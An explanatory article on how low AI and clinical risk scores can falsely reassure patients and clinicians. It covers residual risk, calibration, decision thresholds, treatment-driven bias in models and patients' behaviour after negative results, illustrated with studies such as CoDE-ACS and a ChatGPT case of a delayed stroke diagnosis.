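# False reassurance from AI health predictions: how low risk scores change what patients and clinicians do

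## What a low risk score means and when it justifies doing less

Hospitals, screening programmes and members of the public use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate whether a person has a disease or will develop one. A risk score is any such estimate, whether given as a probability, a grade or a label. A low result is any output that suggests the person is safe, such as a low score, a negative test, a scan on which the software marks nothing, an alarm that stays silent, or a chatbot's advice that a symptom can wait. Most low results are correct. False reassurance occurs when someone who is ill or at real risk gets a low result, and that person or their clinician then does less than they should.

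*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swiss case that shows how this can happen. A 63-year-old man had episodes of double vision within four days of a catheter procedure for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. He first contacted the doctor who had performed the procedure, who called the symptom a harmless after-effect and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it came back. When it did, he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after such a procedure. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that it would soon pass in most cases, but that he should inform his doctor. The man had already thought of a stroke and was hoping for a milder explanation that would spare him the trip, and he stayed at home. About 24 hours later, after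 a third episode, he called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

The chatbot does not deserve all the blame, since a doctor had reassured the man first. Its answer also fitted the question he asked. When Saenger and colleagues asked directly whether the symptom could be a stroke, the chatbot replied that it could and that the patient should not delay. One case can't show how often this happens, and neither can the lawsuit in Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), where a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led to a serious health crisis. The Swiss patient later praised the chatbot's answer as a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment", although it contained no estimate of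 risk. To decide well, he needed to know how likely a stroke still was after the reassuring answer, and how likely it had to be to justify going to hospital.

### From error rates to residual risk

Suppose 10,000 people take a test (test A) for a disease that 100 of them have. Test A has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of ill people, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it correctly leaves 90% of healthy people unflagged. It therefore flags 80 of the ill people and gives the other 20 a low result. It wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy people and gives the other 8,910 a low result. Of the 8,930 people with low results, 20 are ill.

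Residual risk is the chance that a person with a low result has the condition anyway. Here it is 20 in 8,930, or 0.22%. Developers usually publish its complement, the negative predictive value, which is the share of people with a low result who do not have the condition. In this case it is 99.8%.

Test B has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99%. If the same 10,000 people take it, it misses 70 of the 100 who are ill. The residual risk after a low result is 70 in 9,871, or 0.71%. Test B's negative predictive value is therefore 99.3%, which looks almost as good as test A's. But telling all 10,000 people they were healthy, without testing anyone, would have a negative predictive value of 99%. A low result from test B lowers a person's risk only from 1% to 0.7%.

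Medical students learn from the mnemonic SNOUT that a negative result on a sensitive test rules the disease out. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* points out that where a disease is rare, even a test with low sensitivity can have an acceptable negative predictive value. A high negative predictive value is therefore weak evidence that a test is good at finding ill people.

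*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDE-ACS, a model for patients who arrive at hospital with a suspected heart attack. It combines troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, with age, sex, the time since symptoms began, the heart tracing and several other measurements to give a score from 0 to 100 that corresponds to the probability of a heart attack. In the data used to develop it, 3,799 patients had a first troponin reading below the usual limit, and 132 of them (3.5%) were having a heart attack. Among the patients in this group who scored under 3, 99.5% were not having a heart attack (the negative predictive value). But the sensitivity was 90.2%, which means that about one in ten of the patients who were having a heart attack also scored under 3. Adding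 a second troponin reading raised the sensitivity to 95.5%, roughly halving the number of missed heart attacks, but the negative predictive value stayed at 99.5% and so did not reflect the improvement.

CoDE-ACS is much better than test B, since a low score in that group lowered the estimated risk from 3.5% to 0.5%. It also performed well in 10,286 new patients from six countries, 13% of whom had a heart attack. On arrival, 61% scored under 3, and that threshold had a negative predictive value of 99.6% and a sensitivity of 97.9%.

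### The same result in a different group

Residual risk depends on how common the disease is among the people who take the test. Suppose test A is used in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients are ill, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is a generous assumption. Of 10,000 patients, 2,000 are ill, and test A misses 400 of them. It gives a low result to 7,200 of the 8,000 healthy patients. The residual risk is now 400 in 7,600, or 5.3%.

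| Test and setting | Ill people | Ill people with a low result | All low results | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, 1% ill | 100 | 20 | 8,930 | 0.22% |
| Test B, 1% ill | 100 | 70 | 9,871 | 0.71% |
| Test A, 20% ill | 2,000 | 400 | 7,600 | 5.3% |

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) sets out a shorter way to do this calculation. The method converts the starting probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the result. For a low result, the likelihood ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, for test A and 0.7/0.99, or 0.71, for test B. A low result from test A therefore reduces the odds of disease by more than three quarters, and one from test B reduces them by less than a third. These reductions are the same in any setting where the error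 rates hold, but the patient's final probability of disease also depends on the starting probability.

Published figures show the same pattern. In *Screening for Alcohol Problems*, the chance of risky drinking after a negative questionnaire was 2% where 10% of the population drank at risky levels, and 4% where 20% did. *Copeptin*, a review of a blood marker that doctors combine with troponin, reports on a chest pain unit where 46.5% of patients were having a heart attack. The negative predictive value there was 97.3%, so about one in 37 patients with negative results was having a heart attack.

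This makes it risky to apply a reported figure in a different setting. According to *ESR Essentials*, a European guide to performance measures for AI in radiology, about half of the cases in studies for regulatory approval commonly have the disease, mainly because this keeps the studies small. At that rate, test A would have a residual risk of 18%, which doesn't match its residual risk in either the clinic or the general population. A hospital has to recompute the residual risk from its own patients.

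### Calibration, and what a "low" label hides

A risk score can be more informative than a positive or negative result because each person gets their own number. That number can be taken at face value only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the event happens. The usual test, given in *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), is that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have or develop the condition.

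A model can be good at ranking ill people above healthy ones and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year heart disease risk, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. The models ranked people almost equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but one overestimated risk. At the usual cut-off of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model. Overestimates lead to overtreatment. A model that underestimates risk can falsely reassure people who need attention by giving them low scores, even if it ranks every patient correctly.

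Even a well-calibrated 3% risk is an average over the patients who receive that score, and some of them are in more danger than others. Van Calster and colleagues consider it utopian to aim for a model whose risks are correct for every possible combination of patient characteristics.

A label averages over even more people than a score does. CoDE-ACS labels every patient who scores under 3 as low-probability, and the residual risk of that group was 0.4%. But if the scores are accurate, a patient who scores 2.9 has a risk near 3%, about seven times the group's figure, while a patient with the same label who scores 0.1 has almost none. The score is therefore a better guide than the label for a decision about one patient.

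### The threshold for acting

Whether 0.4% or 5% is low enough to wait depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the person is ill. Let B be the benefit of acting on an ill person, compared with leaving them alone, and let C be the cost of acting on a healthy one: the money, the worry, and the harm from tests or treatment they did not need. Acting brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile when

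pB > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C / (B + C).

This is the threshold for acting. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea to clinicians in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two thresholds, one for when to start testing and one for when to skip the test and treat. If B is fifty times C, the threshold for acting is 1/51, or about 2%. In the general population, a low result from test A leaves a risk of 0.22%, far below the threshold, so waiting is justified. The same result from the same test in the specialist clinic leaves a risk of 5.3%, which is too high to justify waiting.

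In the general population, the risk was 1% before anyone took the test, so waiting was already the right choice. A low result from test A may calm people but should not change what they do. The test helps by flagging a higher-risk group, in which 80 of 1,070 people, or 7.5%, are ill. With a threshold of 2%, a low result from test A changes the right decision only where between about 2% and 8% of the people tested are ill. For test B the range is 2% to 2.7%, so there are almost no groups in which a low result from it should persuade anyone to do less.

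People often find it hard to put numbers on B and C, so Nixon and colleagues rearrange the formula to compute (1 − p)/p. This ratio is how many times worse it must be to miss an ill person than to act on a healthy one for action to be worthwhile. Their example is a 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her is at least 16 times worse than treating her unnecessarily. They judge that it is not, and recommend waiting. After a low result, the ratio is the number of healthy people reassured for each ill person reassured. With test A, that is 445 in the general population and 18 in the clinic.

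Any cut-off that doctors already use implies a ratio between the harm of missing a disease and the harm of unnecessary investigation. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For *Suspected cancer* (2015), experts at NICE, England's guideline body, agreed on a much lower cut-off for urgent referral, a 3% risk of cancer, which implies a ratio of about 32. The previous guideline had few recommendations at levels below 5%. NICE lowered the threshold to improve diagnosis, after weighing the expense and clinical drawbacks of investigating more people.

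Dutch general practitioners have come close to stating the ratio for chest pain. In the national survey *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, most wanted no more than 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, which draws on a survey by the same research group, puts the limit at 50 for each real case of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the unstable angina that can lead to one). That limit corresponds to a risk threshold of about 2%.

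It is less clear how many missed cases doctors will tolerate. The survey paper puts the general practitioners' target at 0.1 to 1.0%, while the paper on the HEART scores reports that they accept 0.5 to 2.5%. Most emergency physicians want the figure below 1%. Yet *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites an analysis by Kline and colleagues suggesting that 2% might be acceptable, because further testing also does harm. The denominator matters too. In new patients, a CoDE-ACS score under 3 missed 2.1% of all heart attacks, but only 0.4% of the patients with such a score were having one. The system therefore meets a 1% limit if it applies to the share of low-scoring patients having a heart attack, but not if it applies to the share of heart attacks missed. A hospital that adopts such a limit should say which it means.

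The threshold also depends on what "doing less" involves, and it is much lower for ending care than for postponing it. Suppose the clinic sends patients with low results home but sees them again the next day, and this recovers most of the benefit of acting at once. If the benefit of acting immediately falls from fifty times C to fifteen times C, the threshold rises to 6%, and test A's residual risk of 5.3% becomes acceptable.

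### A patient's risk and a model's confidence

The probability that a patient is ill differs from model confidence, which is the probability that the system's answer is right. The two are easy to confuse because both are given as percentages. If a chatbot's output gives 95% confidence that a symptom is harmless, and that figure is well calibrated, there is still a 5% chance that the symptom is not harmless. That is well above a threshold of 2%, so the patient should see a doctor, even though 95% sounds strongly reassuring.

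The certainty of a risk estimate also matters. Two people might each get a score of 1%. The model's developers had data on thousands of patients like the first, but very few with the second person's rare clotting disorder. For her, 1% is a poor estimate, and her true risk might be 0.2% or 10%. The threshold is the same for both, but one more question or a cheap further test is worth much more to her, which the score alone doesn't show.

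A residual risk estimate can be wrong because nobody knows exactly how common the disease is in the patient's group. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* finds that when the disease is rare, this uncertainty affects the negative predictive value less than the positive predictive value. With Test A, if the share of ill people in the general population were 0.5% or 2% instead of 1%, the residual risk would be 0.11% or 0.45%, and waiting would still be right. Larger errors about sicker groups are more serious. A clinic that believes 5% of its patients are ill will calculate a residual risk of 1.2% and send people home, but if 20% are actually ill, the residual risk is 5.3%.

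### What reassurance achieves, and how it does harm

In the general population, test A correctly reassures 445 healthy people for every ill person it misses. Correct reassurance is valuable. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), people prone to health anxiety described AI answers as calmer and more proportionate than web search results. Others, who usually put off seeing a doctor, said that AI had prompted them to go. These are self-reports, so they cannot show whether the reassurance was justified.

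Low risk scores could save hospitals time and beds. CoDE-ACS put 61% of patients in its low-probability group on arrival, compared with 27% for a fixed troponin cut-off, at a similar negative predictive value. Only 0.3% of the low-probability patients died of heart disease within a year, compared with 2.8% of those with intermediate scores and 4.2% of those with high ones. However, *Acute coronary syndromes*, a 2025 review, notes that a standard European troponin pathway had a slightly higher negative predictive value on outside data, and calls for more testing before anyone relies on the score.

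A quicker all-clear does not always free up time. In August 2026, the European Society of Cardiology announced the results of PRESC1SE-MI, a trial that compared repeat blood testing after one hour with repeat testing after three (ESC, 2026). The faster schedule was as safe, but patients spent just as long in the emergency department, and no more of them went straight home.

These gains must be weighed against the possible harm to ill people who get low results. A missed case becomes false reassurance only when the patient or clinician changes course because of the low result. If the 20 ill people whom test A misses carry on exactly as they would have done without it, the result has not harmed them. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026) describes how a reliable tool could cut needless visits, while an unreliable one could fail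 to recognise cases that need urgent care. A reassured patient may stay at home, as the Swiss patient did, or ignore a worsening symptom. Someone with a clear result from a blood test that screens for many cancers may skip the next scheduled screening.

Clinicians can do less in ways that the patient never sees. A radiologist may look more briefly at a scan on which the software has marked nothing, a habit that researchers call automation complacency. An emergency doctor may move a low-scoring patient down the queue or skip a blood test. The Swiss patient knew he had asked a chatbot and could have doubted its answer, but a patient whose doctor did less because of a low score may hear only that everything looks fine and not know that a model was involved.

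## How models give low scores to patients who are in danger

Models often miss patients in danger for systematic reasons, even though residual risk is calculated as if these misses happened by chance. A model can rank patients well and give probabilities that are right on average, yet give a low score to the same kind of endangered patient every time. The cause is usually the records its developers used or what doctors do with its scores.

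### Treatment that hides the danger

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem with one method, which produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's later account, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and reach a doctor sooner.

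The low score was a fair description of what happens to asthmatic patients who get intensive care, but it was dangerously wrong for the project's purpose of deciding who could do without a hospital bed.

Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 for ranking patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still decided not to use them on patients. They could have fixed the asthma error, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not see what similar errors the networks contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt, aggressive care and so been given low risk scores. Logistic regression had the same asthma error, but an analyst could find the weight attached to asthma and change it.

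Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of model that graphs what each patient characteristic contributes to the score, and an expert can delete or redraw any of the graphs. On one of the old project's datasets, it ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 against 0.843). Asthma again seemed to protect patients. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that the original project had missed.

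More recent records contain the same kind of pattern. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) examines three decades of intensive care at one American hospital. Very high blood sodium is dangerous, yet the risk of death fell once sodium passed 150 mEq/L, and patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. Doctors gave patients with these high levels more water and electrolytes. For creatinine, a marker of kidney failure, this reversal was stronger in the newest records than in older ones, probably because treatment had improved. A model trained on these data could steer care away from the patients who benefit from it most.

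One method for finding the effects of treatment searches each risk curve for a sudden jump, or for a peak in the middle followed by a fall. Either shape suggests that treatment starts at that point. The method can't show how high the risk would have been without treatment, and sparse data can also produce jumps.

The effect is often smaller in preventive medicine. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of QRISK3, which British general practitioners use to decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. QRISK3 estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers ignored that some people started statins during the follow-up. A person may therefore get a low score partly because similar people later took the drug.

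Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, measured the size of this error in 1.7 million English patients. For men aged 65, the average ten-year risk was 17.3% when the model ignored later statin use and 18.5% when it accounted for it. Few patients crossed the 10% threshold at which British guidelines recommend treatment. The error was small because statins cut risk by only about a quarter and only about one in seven of these patients started them. It was larger in the asthma case because intensive care was highly effective and most asthmatic patients received it.

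Telling an ordinary model that a treated patient is untreated doesn't give the patient's risk without treatment. van Geloven and colleagues describe a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. PREDICT, a New Zealand model, estimates her five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 15%. If her doctor changes the entry for medication to "no", the estimate drops to 11%. This is not because the drug is harming her. People who take it tend to have a history of high blood pressure that the model does not include, so the 11% describes healthier people than her.

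To advise a patient about stopping a drug, a doctor needs to know her risk if she stops and her risk if she continues. Statisticians call this prediction under intervention. One common approach sets the drug's effect in the model to the value found in trials, but this can make later risk scores too low. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. Suppose treatment lowers a patient's systolic blood pressure from 140 to 130. At the next visit, the model counts both the full benefit of the drug and the lower blood pressure, even though much of the drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure. The paper's method instead keeps the blood pressure from before treatment in the model. In data on 4 million British patients, this removed the inconsistency without making the model worse at ranking patients by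 risk, although the method depends on measurements from an arbitrary first visit.

Another correction limits what a model can learn. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, used published studies to fix the direction, and often the size, of known risk factors' effects before training. In a group of 6,814 American adults, ordinary machine learning models predicted that lowering cholesterol would raise risk for 46% to 100% of participants. In the constrained model, lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L cut the predicted risk of cardiovascular death by 13.5%, close to the 14% found in trials. The method needs good prior evidence about each factor. The tests used past cohorts, so they don't show what happens when doctors act on the scores.

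### When acting on a score changes the outcome

Once doctors use a score, their decisions change the outcomes that a hospital later uses to check it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can harm patients through these decisions and then rank them by risk more accurately than it did before doctors used it.

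Their example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a centre treats everyone: 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 are alive after six months, and 100 with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 are. A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival rates of 40% and 60%. To spare people the side effects, the centre then treats only patients with a predicted chance of survival above 50%. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. Without it, only 20 of the 100 patients with those tumours survive six months, while survival in the other group doesn't change. The policy leads to 20 more deaths by six months, but the model's ranking score rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more.

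Unlike the bleak prediction in that example, a reassuring prediction tends to become less accurate when people act on it. Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 pneumonia patients, and a model correctly predicts that, under hospital care, half have a 20% risk of death and half have a 5% risk. The hospital then starts sending the low-risk half home, where 15% of them die.

| Group | Prediction | Result before the new policy | Result after it |
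|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% survive | 40% survive | 20% survive |
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% survive | 60% survive | 60% survive |
| Pneumonia, low score | 5% die | 5% die | 15% die |
| Pneumonia, high score | 20% die | 20% die | 20% die |

The ranking score for pneumonia falls from 0.67 to 0.54, so the hospital has a chance to notice, but it still has to interpret the fall correctly. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and now treated the high-risk half successfully, the score would also fall, because treatment would have saved people the model predicted would die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore argue that a change in accuracy means little unless the previous treatment policy is known. They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, either it didn't change anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference.

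When a model predicts a diagnosis, a low score can lead doctors to investigate less, and the cases they miss make the risk look lower than it is. Hospitals record nearly every death, but they record a cancer only if somebody finds it. Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 2%, and 20 of them have cancer. Doctors used to investigate everyone and found all 20. Because of the low score, they now investigate one in ten and find two, and the other 18 cancers are not diagnosed until after the follow-up period. The recorded rate is then 0.2%, so the original score looks too high. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it will give similar people a score of 0.2%.

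Retraining can also make predictions too bleak when a low predicted chance of survival leads a hospital to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, whose predicted survival is 9%. The hospital reserves a life-support machine for people with at least a 10% chance, so the patient dies without it. After retraining, similar patients have a predicted survival of 0%. The paper also describes a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If doctors respond well, they prevent the fall, and the model seems to overestimate the risk. A developer who then "corrects" the model will lower the scores of the patients whom the warnings protected.

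The best safeguard is a trial that randomly assigns some wards or clinicians to use the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Such trials take years, and the model may be out of date when they end. A less demanding design compares patients just above and just below the score that triggers treatment. These patients are much alike, so a difference in their outcomes suggests that the treatment had an effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this design to models that change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which requires hospitals to record the decisions that a score affected.

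Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' documents on monitoring focus mainly on predictive performance. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, the main reporting guideline for prediction models does not require developers to report how treating patients in response to a score might affect the model's performance.

### Accurate on average, wrong for a group

A model can predict the right total number of events but the wrong number for particular groups. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (2026) describes a model fitted to 487 stroke patients in northern Israel to predict death in hospital from age, sex, stroke severity and a blood marker of inflammation. The model predicted 41 deaths in total, and 41 patients died. But it predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, of whom 31 died, and 15.6 among Arab patients, of whom 10 died. 22% more Jewish patients died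 than the model predicted.

The study is small. The margin of error for each group includes perfect calibration, and the evidence for a difference between the groups is borderline (p = 0.048). Hospitals that run the same check on their own patients will often have this problem, because a group small enough to be overlooked may also have too few events to measure the error well.

Researchers can check a model by comparing predicted with actual events in each group and at each level of risk. *Prediction of cardiovascular disease risk in women* (2026) did this for PREVENT, the American Heart Association's set of risk equations, in 3,983 women. Predictions were accurate at low and middle levels of risk but too low at the highest levels, and they were least accurate for women aged 65 to 79. These women already had the highest scores in the group, so the error is less likely to have left them without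 attention than the same error at low scores.

Developers often respond by adjusting the model's output for each group. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026) adjusted an American heart-risk equation by sex and ethnicity in Singapore. Calibration improved across the groups in the first of two cohorts. It also improved in the second, but the predicted risks were still partly wrong for Chinese men and for Chinese and Malay women.

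Neither the check nor the adjustment helps when the records are wrong. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, 2022) examines the common practice of counting untested people as healthy. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups are ill, and doctors test 90% of the ill people in one group but only 45% in the other. The recorded illness rates will be 9% and 4.5%. A model can match these rates exactly and still understate the second group's risk by more than half, and a calibration chart based on the same records will look perfect.

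To detect this, developers can compare how often doctors test patients from different groups who have similar symptoms and measurements. They can also check the scores against an outcome that is recorded even if nobody orders a test, such as death. Another approach is to treat untested people's health as unknown instead of assuming they are healthy. However, the people doctors choose to test are usually sicker than the rest, so a model trained only on them must be corrected for that difference.

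### A ten-year score and a lifetime of risk

Some low scores are accurate but cover too short a period. Take a 35-year-old woman who smokes and has high cholesterol, and suppose her risk of a heart attack or stroke is 2% over the next ten years. If she reaches 45 without one, her risk over the following decade is 5%, then 12% from 55 and 22% from 65. Her chance of having at least one by the age of 75 is

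1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.78) = 36%,

if one leaves out deaths from other causes, which would lower it somewhat. With a treatment threshold of 10% over ten years, she won't qualify for a statin on this basis until some time around her fifties, although damage to the arteries builds up over decades. The score of 2% is correct. It becomes false reassurance if she or her doctor takes it to mean that her smoking and cholesterol can wait.

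Ten-year risk depends heavily on age. In the English data that Xu and colleagues used, every man over 69 and every woman over 76 had a predicted ten-year risk above 10%, whatever their other risk factors. Young adults with several risk factors can have a predicted risk well below 10%. A clinic can see this effect in its own patients by listing who crosses its threshold at each age.

The usual correction is to show a second figure for a longer period. PREVENT gives 30-year estimates for adults under 60, and NICE suggests that doctors consider a lifetime risk tool for people whose ten-year risk is under 10%. This helps when discussing smoking or diet, but it is harder to turn into a treatment threshold, because many people have a high lifetime risk and a 30-year forecast depends on assumptions about the treatment people will receive in the meantime. The longer forecast is therefore even more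 vulnerable to the error that ignoring statins causes in a ten-year score. van Geloven and colleagues advise developers to choose the period to suit the decision the score will inform.

### Missing tests and old data

In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues studied, a value of zero often meant that staff had not measured something or had assumed it was normal. The model gave patients a lower risk if their blood urea, which can indicate kidney trouble, had not been measured. That made sense in the original records, where doctors tended not to order the test for patients who seemed well. But if a hospital runs the model as soon as patients arrive, a missing value means only that nobody has done the test yet, and the model still lowers the patient's risk score.

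Whether a patient has had a test can matter even when the model doesn't use the result. *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure* (2026) describes a model for patients who may never have had a urine albumin test. The model was well calibrated overall, but it tended to underestimate risk for patients who had had the test and overestimate it for those who had not, though the differences in absolute risk were small. A likely reason for the pattern is that doctors order the test for patients who worry them.

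Many systems replace a missing value with the population average, which makes an unusual patient look typical. Lai and colleagues simulated clinic visits at which five measurements from heart and chest scans were missing. When they filled the gaps with averages, the model predicted only 81 events for every 100 that occurred. When they estimated the missing values from the patient's other data, it predicted 96. Their method also gives less weight to uncertain inputs, which at least halved the number of people who had an event after a confidently low score. It also gives a range around each estimate, and if that range crosses the treatment threshold, it makes sense to obtain the missing measurement before reassuring the patient. A simpler first step for a hospital is to compare how often each input is missing in its own records and in the data used to develop the model.

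Models also go out of date, which can make their risk scores too high or too low. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* (2025) found that a standard prediction tool for IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, overestimated risk in patients who had access to newer drugs. A model underestimates risk if a hospital begins to admit sicker patients than those in the original data, or stops providing a treatment that kept patients safe.

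Regularly updating a model could help, but Balcarcel and colleagues say that there is little evidence or guidance on how to do it, and that frequent updates can introduce new biases. Each month, a hospital could compare predicted and actual events among patients with low scores, and track how many were tested and how many were treated. Without the testing and treatment numbers, it can't tell whether recorded events fell because patients are healthier, treatment has improved, or doctors have stopped looking for these events.

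An individual's score also goes out of date, even if the model stays accurate. British patients are supposed to have their cardiovascular risk reassessed every five years. In the example above, the woman's ten-year risk rises from 5% at age 45 to 12% at 55, so a printout from the first visit would be badly misleading ten years later. In an emergency department, a score can go out of date within hours. Clinicians should not rely on a low CoDE-ACS score from the first troponin reading once they have the second, which catches some heart attacks that the first misses. The record needs to show when staff took the measurements behind a score, because a score calculated today may use a blood test from three years ago.

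## What patients do after a reassuring result

A low result can ease a patient's worry, change how they explain a symptom that appears later, or change habits such as smoking or attending screening. There is little evidence on how often patients ignore a symptom or skip an appointment after a low result. Nearly all of it comes from ordinary tests, such as bowel screening kits, so it applies to AI risk scores only if patients treat those scores like other medical results.

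### Worry

Doctors often order a test mainly to reassure someone who is probably well. Rolfe and Burton's 2013 review, *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease*, pooled 14 randomised trials of such testing in 3,828 patients with complaints such as indigestion, back pain and palpitations. Patients who had a test were as worried about illness afterwards as patients who did not, and their symptoms were as likely to persist. Results on later visits to the doctor varied between trials, but without the outliers they suggested a small reduction. If that reduction is real, a normal result can keep some people away from the doctor without making them feel much better. The findings also mean that correct reassurance may have little benefit for people at low risk, which weakens the case for testing them just to reassure them.

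People who already have a reason to worry seem to get more relief from a reassuring result. Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, ran six focus groups with 35 people in Scotland and England who had recently received a negative result from the national bowel screening programmes. The programmes post people a kit that detects hidden blood in a stool sample. Participants who felt healthy said they had expected the result. Relief was stronger among those with a family history of bowel cancer or an existing complaint such as irritable bowel syndrome.

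A family history raises a person's starting risk of bowel cancer, so some of the people who felt most relieved were still at higher risk than the others after their result. Irritable bowel syndrome makes cancer harder to notice because the symptoms are similar. One woman in the focus groups said she could hardly watch for changes in her bowel habits when they changed every day.

### Later symptoms

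The main evidence on later symptoms concerns people who saw a doctor about a possible sign of cancer and were told they did not have cancer. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of what these people did when the symptom continued or a new one appeared. Many delayed seeking help, and the review attributes the delays to over-reassurance and a lack of support.

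Some patients are over-reassured and put a new symptom down to the earlier, harmless explanation, sometimes years later. A patient with bowel cancer, whose surgeon had found nothing during a colonoscopy, did nothing for about two years despite continued bleeding. A woman who had had four benign breast biopsies told researchers, "The more biopsies I had, the less concerned I was".

The other cause identified in the review is undersupport. Some patients felt dismissed by their doctor and stayed away to avoid looking like hypochondriacs. A man with testicular cancer recalled a doctor telling him off for not accepting a colleague's opinion. Others left with no explanation for their symptoms and no idea what to do if the symptoms continued. A warning about residual risk might help an over-reassured patient, but it would do little for someone who stays away out of embarrassment.

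The review also reports some large delays that are hard to interpret. In a study of 242 people with bowel cancer, those who first received a different diagnosis waited 10.2 months for the right one, compared with 2.4 months for the rest. But a wrong first diagnosis delays the right one even if the patient comes back promptly. Patients whose doctors told them not to worry, or to keep an eye on their symptoms, waited 6.8 months, compared with 4.4 months for the others. This is closer to an effect of reassurance, although doctors probably gave that advice more often when symptoms were mild, and mild symptoms take longer to diagnose. The gap was wider where the doctor had not explained the next steps, at 8.2 months compared with 3.4.

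An Australian survey of 3,005 women with breast symptoms gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. The most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a breast lump, at 15.7%, was having already seen one about it. Some of these women may have been right not to go back, if the lump had not changed.

Fourteen of the 19 studies were purely qualitative, and only three followed patients forward in time. In most of the studies, researchers interviewed people who already knew they had cancer and asked why they had waited. Renzi and colleagues warn that such answers can mask guilt about a neglected symptom. The interviews also leave out people who turned out to be healthy, whether they ignored a symptom after an all-clear or went straight back to the doctor. The studies therefore provide good evidence of how reassurance can delay people in seeking care, but little evidence of how often it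 does.

There is better evidence that patients should go back. At one British hospital, doctors found cancer in 10% of people on a first urgent referral for suspected bowel cancer and in 5% of people on a second referral after an all-clear. That 5% is still above the 3% risk at which NICE recommends urgent referral.

#### Bowel cancer after a negative screen

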